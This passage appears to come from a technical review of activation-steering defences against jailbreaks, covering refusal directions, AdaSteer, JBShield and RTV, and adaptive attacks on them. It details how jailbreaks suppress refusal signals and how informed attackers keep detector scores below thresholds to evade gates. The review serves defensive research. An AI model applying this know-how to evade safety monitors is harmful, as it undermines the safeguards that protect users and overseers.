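The table gives p after steering and what the model does.

| Input (s, p) | No steering | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (3, −1) | −1, answers | 1, refuses | 1, refuses | 0.6, refuses | 0.6, refuses |
| Harmful (1.5, −1.5) | −1.5, answers | 0.5, refuses | −1.5, answers | 0.5, refuses | −0.1, answers |
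| Harmful (3, −2.5) | −2.5, answers | −0.5, answers | −0.5, answers | 0.3, refuses | 0.3, refuses |
| Harmful (−1, 0.5) | 0.5, refuses | 2.5, refuses | 0.5, refuses | 0.9, refuses | −2.7, answers |
| Harmless (0, −1.5) | −1.5, answers | 0.5, refuses | −1.5, answers | 0.5, refuses | −1.9, answers |

All four rules stop the harmful input at (3, −1). At (1.5, −1.5), the harm score is slightly too low to open B's gate. D still pushes that input towards refusal, but the compliance term subtracts 0.6, which leaves the input just short of refusal. At (3, −2.5), B's gate opens, but a push of 2 is too weak, so A and B both fail. At (−1, 0.5), the model would refuse without steering, but D makes it answer.

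C stops all four harmful inputs because it corrects the same coordinate that it reads. The steered value under C is 0.2p + 0.8, so an attacker who lowers p by 1 lowers the steered value by only 0.2, compared with the full 1 under A. The model answers under A once p is −2 or lower, but under C only once p is −4 or lower. A rule that closed the whole gap between p and 1 would put every input at exactly 1.

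*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found a similar contrast between real methods that aim for a set score and those that use one fixed strength. Methods that aim for a set score brought nearly every token close to it, while fixed-strength methods produced a much wider spread, even when the average was the same. The experiment measured precision on ordinary text, with no attacker.

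C also refuses the harmless input. That input has the same p as the harmful one at (1.5, −1.5), so no rule that uses only p can refuse one and answer the other. Distinguishing them requires s, and a rule that relies on s is subject to errors in s. Lowering B's threshold from 2 to 1 would give the right result for both inputs, but B would still fail on a harmful prompt with a score of 0.9. D is more exposed than B because it pushes harder towards compliance as s falls.

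ARGUS applies a correction like C's only when a gate like B's triggers it, so an attacker's input that evades the detection probe goes uncorrected, however precise the correction is.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found real jailbreaks at positions similar to some of these invented ones. They extracted separate harmfulness and refusal directions from Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and measured successful jailbreaks along both at layer 27. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona kept the harmfulness signal but lost the refusal signal, roughly as in (3, −2.5). Requests disguised as code lost both signals and were near the harmless prompts. Reworded requests had a negative harmfulness signal and an active refusal signal, as in (−1, 0.5).

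The model answered the reworded requests even though the refusal signal was active and no steering was applied. This contradicts the example's assumption that a positive p always means refusal, so a steering rule could raise p as intended and still not stop the answer. The two directions were also much closer together around layer 12 than at layer 27. AdaSteer takes its readings at layers 8 and 13 in the same model, where it may be harder for an input to change one signal without the other.

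### AdaSteer's compliance term

AdaSteer's formulas imply that it can behave like rule D, although Zhao and colleagues don't discuss it in those terms. Both of its terms act along the refusal direction, so if κ is the length of the compliance vector relative to the refusal vector at a given layer, the net strength towards refusal is

λ_r − κλ_c

and the edit points towards compliance whenever κλ_c exceeds λ_r. With κ = 1 and the published limits for Llama, the net strength could be anywhere from 0.72 to −0.17. The upper end is so high because λ_c can be negative, in which case the compliance term adds to the push towards refusal. D has no equivalent of this.

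The net edit probably reverses on some inputs. Llama answered more of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts with AdaSteer than without it, even though λ_r on that model never falls below 0.08, so the compliance term presumably outweighed the refusal term for at least some of them. The designers intended this for harmless prompts, but a harmful prompt with the same readings would get the same push toward compliance.

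The published attacks generally did not produce such readings on Llama. Among attack prompts that the undefended model answered, the average λ_c for each attack ranged from −0.11 to 0.10, well below the averages for the harmless sets. On Qwen, one role-play jailbreak reached an average λ_c of 0.31, slightly above the highest average for a harmless set. But its λ_r was also high, and the model refused all 100 of those prompts with AdaSteer, so a high compliance coefficient is not enough on its own for an attack to succeed.

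In Gemma, the refusal term seems to reverse the intervention. The published formula for that model, λ_r = −0.004 p_R + 0.14, turns negative when p_R passes 35, so an input already well towards refusal gets pushed away from it. This could explain why, in the ablations, Gemma refused only 60% of the GCG prompts with the refusal term alone, compared with 90% without any defence. It refused 94% with only the compliance term and 86% with both.

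Of the 21 combinations of model and attack, Gemma under GCG was the only one in which the model refused less often with AdaSteer than with no defence. The GCG prompts that Gemma would have refused anyway may have been past the point where λ_r changes sign. Or steering may have garbled some replies, which the judge would have counted as failures because it checked only for an explicit refusal.

### The harmful answer has to survive

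In the invented example, an attacker can set s and p to any values. A real attacker has to write an input that still produces the harmful answer. Replacing a harmful request with a question about soup will lower the harm score but won't produce that answer.

The margin formula measures only how far the activation has to move. A simple rewording may be enough to cover a long distance, but even a short one may be impossible to cover without changing the request.

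Because an attacker has to keep the request intact, a gate would be well protected if its probe read something the model needed in order to answer. Lowering the probe's score would then spoil the answer. Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment gives some reason to doubt that probes work this way. They built a series of directions running from the best detector, or as close to it as limited data allowed, to the difference in means. They tested each direction for detection and for steering, holding the side effect on unrelated text fixed. In all three models, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered it. In a sweep over layers, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference in means as the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

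A probe can therefore be accurate by using features that usually accompany a concept but have little influence on behaviour. If a harm probe relied on such features, an input could change them and leave the harmful answer intact. Sadeghi and Becker did not study harmfulness or attack any probe, so their result makes such inputs plausible but does not show that they exist.

### Activations that no prompt produces

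Researchers often test a defence by editing activations directly, which is quicker than searching for a prompt. An edit can set an activation to any value, including values that no prompt can produce. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous, and they can produce only finitely many activations at any layer. Activation space is continuous, so almost every point in it corresponds to no prompt.

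This counting argument leaves open the possibility that a steered activation happens to match the natural activation of some other prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that it almost surely does not. (A map is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space, and the map from prompts to activations misses the steered ones.)

The proof builds on a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a function of the model's weights. Transformers consist of smooth operations that make this function real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either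 zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² − 4 is zero only at 2 and −2. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that gives the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialized weights therefore have zero probability of making the activations equal, and gradient descent preserves this property. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

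Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

where Θ is the weights, r′ is the natural activation of a candidate prompt, and r + v is the steered activation of the original. If v is a difference in means over a fixed set of prompts, it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. They construct weights that make g positive, and the rest follows as before. They also consider a vector chosen specifically to make the two activations match at one token. In that case, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

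The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and ordinary gradient descent. The prompts used to compute the steering vector must not all have the same length or share a token at the same position. These conditions are mostly mild. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but in practice rounding can make different activations equal.

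In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no such collisions between ordinary prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The theory doesn't cover clipping or low-precision training, which are both common.

Mishra and colleagues also tested the claim on three models with roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer. For 10 harmful prompts, they removed the refusal direction and searched for a prompt of the same length that would produce the resulting activations, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. The search recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. It could not rule out a matching prompt of a different length, so the general claim depends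 on the proof.

The theorem means that when an edit to the activations makes a model comply, we can't assume that some prompt would produce the same internal state. In a separate experiment with 572 harmful prompts, Mishra and colleagues compared an edit that removes the refusal direction with one simple text attack. On Llama 3 8B, the edit succeeded 99.0% of the time and the text attack 92.8%. On a version of the model trained to withstand changes to its activations, the edit still succeeded 91.0% of the time, but the text attack never did. A stronger text attack might have done better, but the edit's success rate would have been a very poor predictor of this attack's success rate on that model.

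A prompt can also produce the same behaviour as steering without producing the same activations. Mishra and colleagues found that some longer prompts made a small Llama model answer harmful requests more often while moving its activations further from the steered ones. Showing that no prompt can reproduce a particular steering edit therefore doesn't show that the model is safe from prompt-based attacks.

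The theorem also does not show that any gate is secure, because it concerns exact matches and a gate responds to a whole region. Suppose prompts could produce harm scores only in steps of 0.1, and an experimenter closed rule B's gate by editing the score to 1.93. No prompt would score exactly 1.93, but one that scored 1.9 would also keep the gate closed. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. Their proof covers only text, not images, and excludes "soft tokens", which are input vectors that an experimenter can adjust freely.

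A more basic limitation for gated steering is that the theorem applies only to activations with a steering vector added to them. When the gate stays closed, no vector is added, so the activation is by definition one that a prompt can produce.

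## What jailbreaks do to the refusal direction

CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer all push activations along the refusal direction, and AdaSteer also measures an input's position along it. Some detectors use the same measurement. RTV, proposed in *Revisiting JBShield*, compares a prompt's activation with the refusal direction at each layer and looks for unusual values. The model's own refusals also depend on this direction, so a jailbreak that lowers the activation along it can both stop the model from refusing and distort a defence's measurement, even if the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

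### The evidence from 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues linked the direction to refusal by intervening on 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They removed the direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lay along it, at every layer and token. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing the direction cut the refusal rates and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests.

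They also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. Qwen 7B then gave harmful answers to 79.2% of 159 harmful requests, compared with 7.0% before the edit. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and maths hardly moved for most models, so the direction seems fairly specific to refusal. (Accuracy did fall consistently on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes.)

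The name "refusal direction" goes slightly beyond this evidence. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might represent a concept such as harm or danger. If a model refuses whatever it represents as dangerous, adding a danger direction would cause refusals just as well as adding a refusal direction.

Bosco and Srinivasan found that removing the refusal direction affects attack success much less on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful prompts. On plain harmful prompts, removal raised the attack success rate from 10.5% to 41.5%. On jailbreak prompts, the rate was 98.0% without removal and 95.0% with it. One would expect this if the jailbreak had already suppressed the direction, although a rate of 98% had almost no room to rise.

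### How a suffix suppresses the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested whether an adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the model refused, each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the plain instructions and fell to about the level of 128 harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. It stayed high with random suffixes, so adding tokens was not enough to cause the drop.

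The search for the cause focused on the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. These eight normally attend mostly to the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution dropped.

That analysis covered one suffix and one small model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the same type of attack with 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. They focused on the chat-template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the reply. When they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the jailbreaks consistently failed. Blocking the flow to other tokens only occasionally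 made them fail.

Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with a prefilled response that already agreed to help, to check whether the suffix worked only by making the model begin with an agreeable word. For most suffixes, blocking the flow still made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail. They also ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same instruction, but one attack succeeded and the other failed. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made the failed attack succeed in most cases.

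These tokens include the last one in the prompt, where AdaSteer reads activations. A suffix therefore has its strongest effect at the position the defence relies on. The suffix cannot change activations at the request's tokens, because attention only draws on earlier tokens. A detector that read activations there would be immune to suffixes, but an attacker could still put text before the request or reword it.

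Handwritten jailbreaks often weaken the refusal signal, which is the activation's component along the refusal direction. *Centered Ablation* (2026) found this for all eight jailbreak templates it examined, even though the templates shifted activations in rather different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between pairs. However, the reworded requests that Chua and colleagues studied left the refusal signal active.

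### Harm features and refusal features

A jailbreak can suppress refusal without hiding the harm in a request. If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a defence could read the harm signal and restore the refusal. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a direction for harmfulness. That finding seemed to conflict with their own, but both could be right if the directions measure different things.

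In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for separate harm and refusal signals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched for features that affected refusal in seven categories of harmful request, then classed those common to all seven as refusal features and the others as harm features. The labels therefore depend on how many categories a feature affected and on tests of its effect, not on a direct reading of its meaning.

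The refusal features appear to depend on the harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when a much larger set of random features was suppressed.

Yeo and colleagues then compared plainly harmful requests with jailbreaks that disguised the same requests. The table shows how much feature activity fell from the plain version to the disguised one.

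| Features and outcome | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, successful jailbreaks | 73% | 40% |
| Harm features, successful jailbreaks | 49% | 10% |
| Refusal features, failed jailbreaks | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, failed jailbreaks | 30% | 5% |

Successful jailbreaks left most of the harm signal intact in Llama but removed about half of it in Gemma. A detector that relied on harm features would therefore have had a weaker signal in Gemma.

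The same study trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on successful jailbreaks. Because the aim was to track whether the model would refuse, it counted a probe as correct if it classed a jailbreak as harmless. By that standard, a probe on the refusal features was correct for 85% of the jailbreaks on Gemma and 66% on Llama. A guard using that probe to detect harmful prompts would miss those jailbreaks. On Llama, a probe on the full activations classed 97% of the jailbreaks as harmful, but a probe on random features classed 99% as harmful. The test set had no harmless prompts, so these two probes may have been classing nearly every prompt as harmful.

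Steering tests the separation more directly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. The researchers also found that a model may represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it, which could account for some over-refusal.

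*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar result for a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers). The model was asked to classify a request. It declined when steered away from compliance, but classified the request as safe when steered away from perceived harmfulness. This difference suggests that the two directions represent separate concepts.

Here too, a signal that works well for detection can work poorly for steering. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on harmful requests with prefilled responses. A monitor that read the harm representation caught all of these requests and flagged no harmless ones. But when the harm direction was added to restore refusal, the model at the best settings refused 71–83% of the harmful requests and 40–50% of the harmless ones. Adding the direction more strongly ruined the output.

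A detector can also respond to a jailbreak's wording instead of the harmful request it contains. Bosco and Srinivasan put harmless but suspicious-looking prompts into a jailbreak template, and a detector trained on plain harmful prompts flagged 78% of them. A high detection rate on known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a detector detects harm, unless the test also includes harmless requests in the same templates.

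The harm and refusal signals are therefore only partly separate. A gate based on the harm signal should work better than one based on the refusal signal when a jailbreak suppresses only refusal, as most of the successful ones on Llama seem to have done. It would have a smaller advantage on Gemma, and perhaps none against the code-disguised requests in Chua and colleagues' study, where both signals disappeared.

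### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues' data suggest that a single direction does not account for every refusal. After they edited the direction out of Llama 2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when run without its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but to only 22.6% when run with it. Something other than the removed direction must have prevented many harmful answers.

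*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for several kinds of refusal. Directions for safety and content policy refusals formed one cluster, and directions for refusing requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities formed another. Under strong steering, all of them produced nearly the same refusals and over-refusals. At moderate strength, the safety directions increased refusals faster than the others. The directions could easily have seemed interchangeable in an experiment that used only strong steering.

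However, different refusal directions can work through similar mechanisms. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors in three ways, one from a difference in means and two by training. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they traced the connections inside the model that carried its effect, and found that about a tenth of the connections reproduced 85% of it. The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and one vector's set worked well for another.

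They also fixed every attention score at its unsteered value, so steering could not change which tokens the heads attended to. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect, whereas Arditi and colleagues' suffix worked by redirecting attention. This difference may help explain how adding a refusal vector can restore refusal even when a suffix has drawn attention away from the request, though neither study tested the vector and suffix together.

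If many vectors feed one mechanism, a defence that monitors several directions may gain less protection than we would expect from their number. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by training a model to refuse through several directions, so that a jailbreak has to suppress all of them.

### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

Developers also use steering for purposes unrelated to safety, such as changing a model's tone or output format. Adding a vector v at strength m changes an activation's coordinate along the refusal direction by m(v·r̂), where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Any vector not perpendicular to r̂ therefore moves the model towards or away from refusal.

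Suppose a model refuses when its coordinate along the refusal direction is above 0, and a steering vector lowers that coordinate by 2. A plain harmful request at 5 falls to 3, and the model still refuses. If a jailbreak has already lowered the coordinate to 1, the steering vector brings it to −1, and the model answers. A safety test with only plain requests would miss this failure.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models, of 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, towards or away from traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested each on 100 harmful requests. On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With either of two simple jailbreak templates, steering often raised the rate by more than 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the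 largest fall was 50, so some vectors made the models safer. The templates did not adapt to the steering.

For one of the templates, Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with the change in attack success per unit of steering strength. Cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in Qwen 3B. The fitted effect was largest in Qwen 32B, where lowering the cosine similarity by 0.1 corresponded to about 19 more percentage points of attack success per unit of strength. These fits are less secure than the percentages suggest, because the reported correlations and p-values imply only about nine vectors per model.

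The causal evidence is much weaker than the correlation. Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that overlaps with the refusal direction and steered again. The shifts in attack success should have disappeared if that part were their whole cause, but they shrank by only 11–25% on average. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has further dimensions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. Overlap with the refusal direction may also partly be a marker for some other property of the vectors that contributes more to the shifts.

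Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, found the same limit when they steered Qwen2.5 7B towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The model's rate of harmful answers to 320 plain requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%, and removing the refusal component from the vector did not fully reverse the increase. Optimising a new vector to keep the steered activations on harmless prompts and match the unsteered model on harmful ones worked better. The optimisation needed only 32 prompts of each type, but it must be repeated for each new steering vector.

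An attempted defence can backfire for a similar reason. *Centered Ablation* describes an experiment that removed a "jailbreak direction", the average difference in activations between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. This direction pointed largely opposite to the refusal direction, so removing it also removed much of the refusal signal. At one removal strength, Qwen's refusal rate on plain harmful prompts fell from 91% to 3%.

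Some benign steering weakens safety enough to raise attack success even without a jailbreak. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models either to comply more readily or to reply in JSON, a structured data format. Compliance steering raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on 400 plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%, which is not very surprising because the compliance vector was the reverse of a refusal vector. JSON steering moves each activation to a set position along a formatting direction, so its strength depends on the input. Although nothing in its design concerns safety, it raised the rate on Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%.

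Xiong and colleagues also used an automated attack that revised its prompts in response to the steered model's replies, without access to the activations or the steering. Its success rate on Llama 2 7B was 77% without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

The most relevant case for safety controls is steering meant to reduce over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five methods on four models. They trained the vectors to make models answer harmless requests that look harmful, and included examples of refused harmful requests so that the models would keep refusing those. They then used a separate classifier to measure safety on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 jailbreak prompts, which combined 100 harmful requests with 25 published jailbreaks that did not target the steering.

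The table gives each model's unsteered score, followed in brackets by the range of changes across the five methods in percentage points.

| Model | Answers to harmless lookalikes | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 97% (−10 to +1) | 55% (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 88% (−3 to +5) | 60% (−18 to −5) |
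| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% (+16 to +32) | 95% (−8 to +1) | 92% (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% (+9 to +18) | 92% (+4) | 60% (−16 to −10) |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. On plain harmful requests, most changes were small and some were improvements. Gemma shows this contrast most clearly, because every method made it look slightly safer on plain harmful requests but less safe under jailbreaks.

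One of the five methods makes its steering vector perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusal. It largely preserved safety on plain requests but still lost 9 to 25 points under jailbreaks. Like the removal tests by Li et al. and Aravindan et al., this result suggests that protecting one refusal direction is not enough.

Goyal and Daumé argue that the jailbreaks move harmful requests towards the region of activation space that harmless requests occupy. They plotted activations from one layer of Qwen, and the jailbreak prompts were much closer to the harmless ones than plain harmful prompts were. Steering that encourages compliance in that region therefore encourages it for the jailbreaks too.

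## Tests of steering rules by attackers who know them

Few researchers have tested input-conditioned steering with attacks designed to defeat it. The most detailed test is of JBShield, a 2025 defence that pairs a jailbreak detector with a steering rule.

### JBShield's two scores

JBShield gives each prompt two scores, both computed from the activation at the last token. The toxic score measures how much the prompt resembles harmful prompts rather than harmless ones. The jailbreak score measures how much the prompt resembles jailbreaks rather than plain harmful requests.

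To find the toxic direction, the designers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and took the direction that best accounts for the differences. They found the jailbreak direction in the same way from jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts, with a separate direction and layer for each family of jailbreak. The scores for a new prompt are

toxic score = cos(h − mean(harmless), toxic direction)

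jailbreak score = cos(h − mean(harmful), jailbreak direction)

where h is the prompt's activation at the layer chosen for that score.

The detector flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds, so an attacker can evade it by keeping either score below its threshold. Requiring both also means the detector misses some jailbreaks that a single score would catch, even when nobody is trying to evade it. If jailbreaks had a 90% chance of reaching each threshold, independently, the detector would flag only 81% of them.

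JBShield's steering step uses the two scores separately. It adds a multiple of the toxic direction to the activation when the toxic score reaches its threshold, and subtracts a multiple of the jailbreak direction when the jailbreak score reaches its own. A prompt that keeps only one score below its threshold should therefore still receive the other change.

*Revisiting JBShield* tested JBShield's detector and its steering on Llama 3 8B. The attacker had white-box access to the model and the defence, but could only add text to the end of a request. An attack on the detector succeeded if the detector did not flag the prompt and a judge model rated the reply unsafe. In the main tests, the attack success rate reached 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the steering. The original JBShield paper had reported 0% for its own adaptive test, but it described that test only briefly and the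 code was not public, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Attacks were much more successful when they took JBShield into account. Those that used Llama's activations but ignored the defence succeeded with at most 6.1% of their candidate prompts. Many papers would have called such a test white-box, and it would have made JBShield look very strong. The researchers had calibrated JBShield on the same family of attack that they then used against it, so unfamiliarity with the attack doesn't explain why JBShield failed.

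The denominator of these percentages is the number of candidate prompts that the search produced. In the setting with the highest rates, the search started from 100 requests and produced candidates for 88 of them, so 53.4% is 47 requests and 30.7% is 27. A simpler version of the attack produced 94 candidates and succeeded against the detector with 47 of them, or 50.0%. The increase from 50.0% to 53.4% therefore comes entirely from the smaller denominator.

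The researchers also recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of prompts and reran the attack each time. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Calibration prompts of each type | Candidates from 100 requests | Successes against the detector | Successes against the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 52 (59.0%) | 29 (32.9%) |
| 20 | 87 | 38 (43.6%) | 23 (26.4%) |
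| 30 | 88 | 47 (53.4%) | 27 (30.7%) |
| 40 | 92 | 59 (64.1%) | 35 (38.0%) |
| 50 | 89 | 48 (53.9%) | 29 (32.5%) |

With 40 calibration prompts of each type, both rates are higher than the maximums in the paper's abstract. There is no clear trend, so more calibration data of the same kind probably wouldn't have fixed the problem.

In all five rows, every candidate still reached the jailbreak threshold and none reached the toxic one. If the steering treats the two scores separately, it was still subtracting the jailbreak direction from these prompts, which could explain why it held up better than the detector. But *Revisiting JBShield* elsewhere describes the steering as acting on prompts the detector has classed as jailbreaks. In that case, it would not have acted on these prompts, and the lower success rate would need another explanation.

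### Fifteen similarities and a distance

The same paper proposes replacing the detector with Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV computes the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, which the researchers call a fingerprint. They calibrated RTV on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, recording each group's average fingerprint and how the 15 numbers vary together.

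RTV compares a new fingerprint f with each group by its Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where μ is the group's average and Σ its covariance matrix. With one number, this is just a count of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also allows for correlations between them. Suppose two similarities each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A prompt with both similarities 0.1 above average has a distance of 1.03. A prompt with one similarity 0.1 above average and the other 0.1 below has a distance of 4.47, because ordinary prompts hardly ever show that pattern.

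RTV measures a prompt's distance from the harmless group and from the harmful group, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of ordinary prompts exceed it. RTV therefore detects unusual prompts rather than harmful ones. A plain harmful request should pass because it is close to the harmful group, and the model then has to refuse it without RTV's help.

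A covariance matrix for 15 numbers has 120 separate entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100 prompts. The researchers used a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, but this was not enough with only 10 prompts per group. The threshold was 11.03 instead of 4.71, and detection of the attack on JBShield fell from 100% to 79.3%.

With its false-positive rate set to 5%, RTV flagged all 164 test prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. It also flagged 7% of harmless test prompts and 3% of plain harmful ones. At a stricter 1% setting, it flagged 133 of the 164. These prompts were designed against JBShield, so the test doesn't show whether RTV could withstand an attack designed against it.

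To test RTV directly, the researchers gave the attacker the refusal direction, the layers and tokens RTV reads, its calibration statistics and its threshold. They tried two attacks on 100 requests each. The better attack got harmful answers past RTV for 7 requests and the other for 4. That is far below the 47 successes against JBShield, although 7 successes in 100 requests are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

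The better attack also needed 13 times as many optimisation steps as the attack on JBShield, an average of 514.5 against 39.6. Most of that average comes from failed attempts, many of which ran to the 600-step limit, so the ratio depends heavily on the limit the researchers chose. Successful attempts took an average of 181 steps, about 4.6 times the JBShield average. The researchers argue that these were the easy requests, and that more steps would not have helped with the rest. They may be right, but seven successes are limited evidence for that conclusion.

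RTV did worse against ordinary jailbreaks. The researchers tested 50 prompts from each of nine published types, none adapted to target RTV. It flagged every prompt for five of the types, but only 72% for AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreaks, and 58% for PAIR, in which another language model writes and revises the request. JBShield flagged 97% of the AutoDAN prompts and 77% of the PAIR prompts, but it had been given 30 examples of each type of jailbreak, whereas RTV had none.

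The PAIR result gives reason to doubt that 7% is the worst case. RTV missed 42% of PAIR's fluent prompts, which were not designed to evade it, and an attacker who knows everything about RTV could also write fluent prompts. The 42% is not an attack success rate, because some of the missed prompts might not have obtained a harmful answer. But the two informed attacks only added text to the end of a request, which is apparently not the style of prompt that RTV is worst at detecting.

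These results all come from one model, and the layers would have to be chosen again for any other. The researchers did not test attacks that adjust embeddings directly. They note that attacks in earlier work evaded detectors that apply the same distance measure to raw activations, and they leave open whether RTV's smaller set of features would be harder to evade.

### A sign error in the explanation

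*Revisiting JBShield* attributes RTV's robustness to the attacker having two goals that can't be achieved together. The attacker has to move the activation away from the refusal direction to get an answer, but looking harmless requires matching the harmless fingerprint, which according to the paper means a positive similarity to the refusal direction.

This conflict is inconsistent with the paper's own definition of the refusal direction, which at each layer is

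r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

It follows that the two averages differ along r by

(mean(harmful) − mean(harmless))·r = |r|²

which can't be negative. Harmful prompts must therefore lie further along r, on average, than harmless ones. The paper's plots have it the other way round, with harmless prompts mostly positive and harmful prompts negative. The plots show cosine similarities, which divide each projection by the activation's length, but that is very unlikely to account for a consistent reversal. Either the definition or the plots probably have the wrong sign.

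The explanation depends on which sign is right. If harmless prompts score low on the direction that causes refusal, as the definition implies, then moving a prompt away from refusal also brings it closer to the harmless group. The same change would then mostly serve both of the attacker's goals. Arditi and colleagues observed something like this in Qwen 1.8B, where an adversarial suffix lowered a prompt's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions.

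The 7% result is a measurement and doesn't depend on the explanation. Without the explanation, though, there is much less reason to expect better attacks to fail too.

The result may also arise because an attacker has to control several layers at once. The prompts from the attack on JBShield had similarities near zero at layer 18, between the two ordinary groups, but moved towards the harmful group by layer 32. An attacker who gets the fingerprint right at one layer may get it wrong at another, and this would hold whatever the sign.

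The evidence for it is weak, though. A version of RTV that read only layer 18 still flagged 97.56% of those prompts, and one that read layers 18 and 32 had a slightly higher AUROC than the full version. The extra layers might matter more against an attacker who targets RTV, but the adaptive attacks ran only against the three-layer version.

### What an informed test of AlphaSteer would need

AlphaSteer uses a learned map that applies almost no steering to harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues compared it with other defences on seven published types of jailbreak. All seven predate AlphaSteer, so its high defence success rates are evidence about attacks that were not designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew the map could search for a prompt that receives too little steering to prevent a harmful answer.

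The search would have to be long enough. In the better attack on RTV, the successful attempts took 181 steps on average, so a limit of 100 steps would have missed at least one of them. Step counts are not directly comparable between attacks, because the number of model queries per step can vary. A plot of success rate against the number of steps would be more informative than the rate at any single limit. If the curve flattened well before the last step, a longer search would probably help that attack very little, but if it was still rising, the measured rate would depend on where the search stopped.

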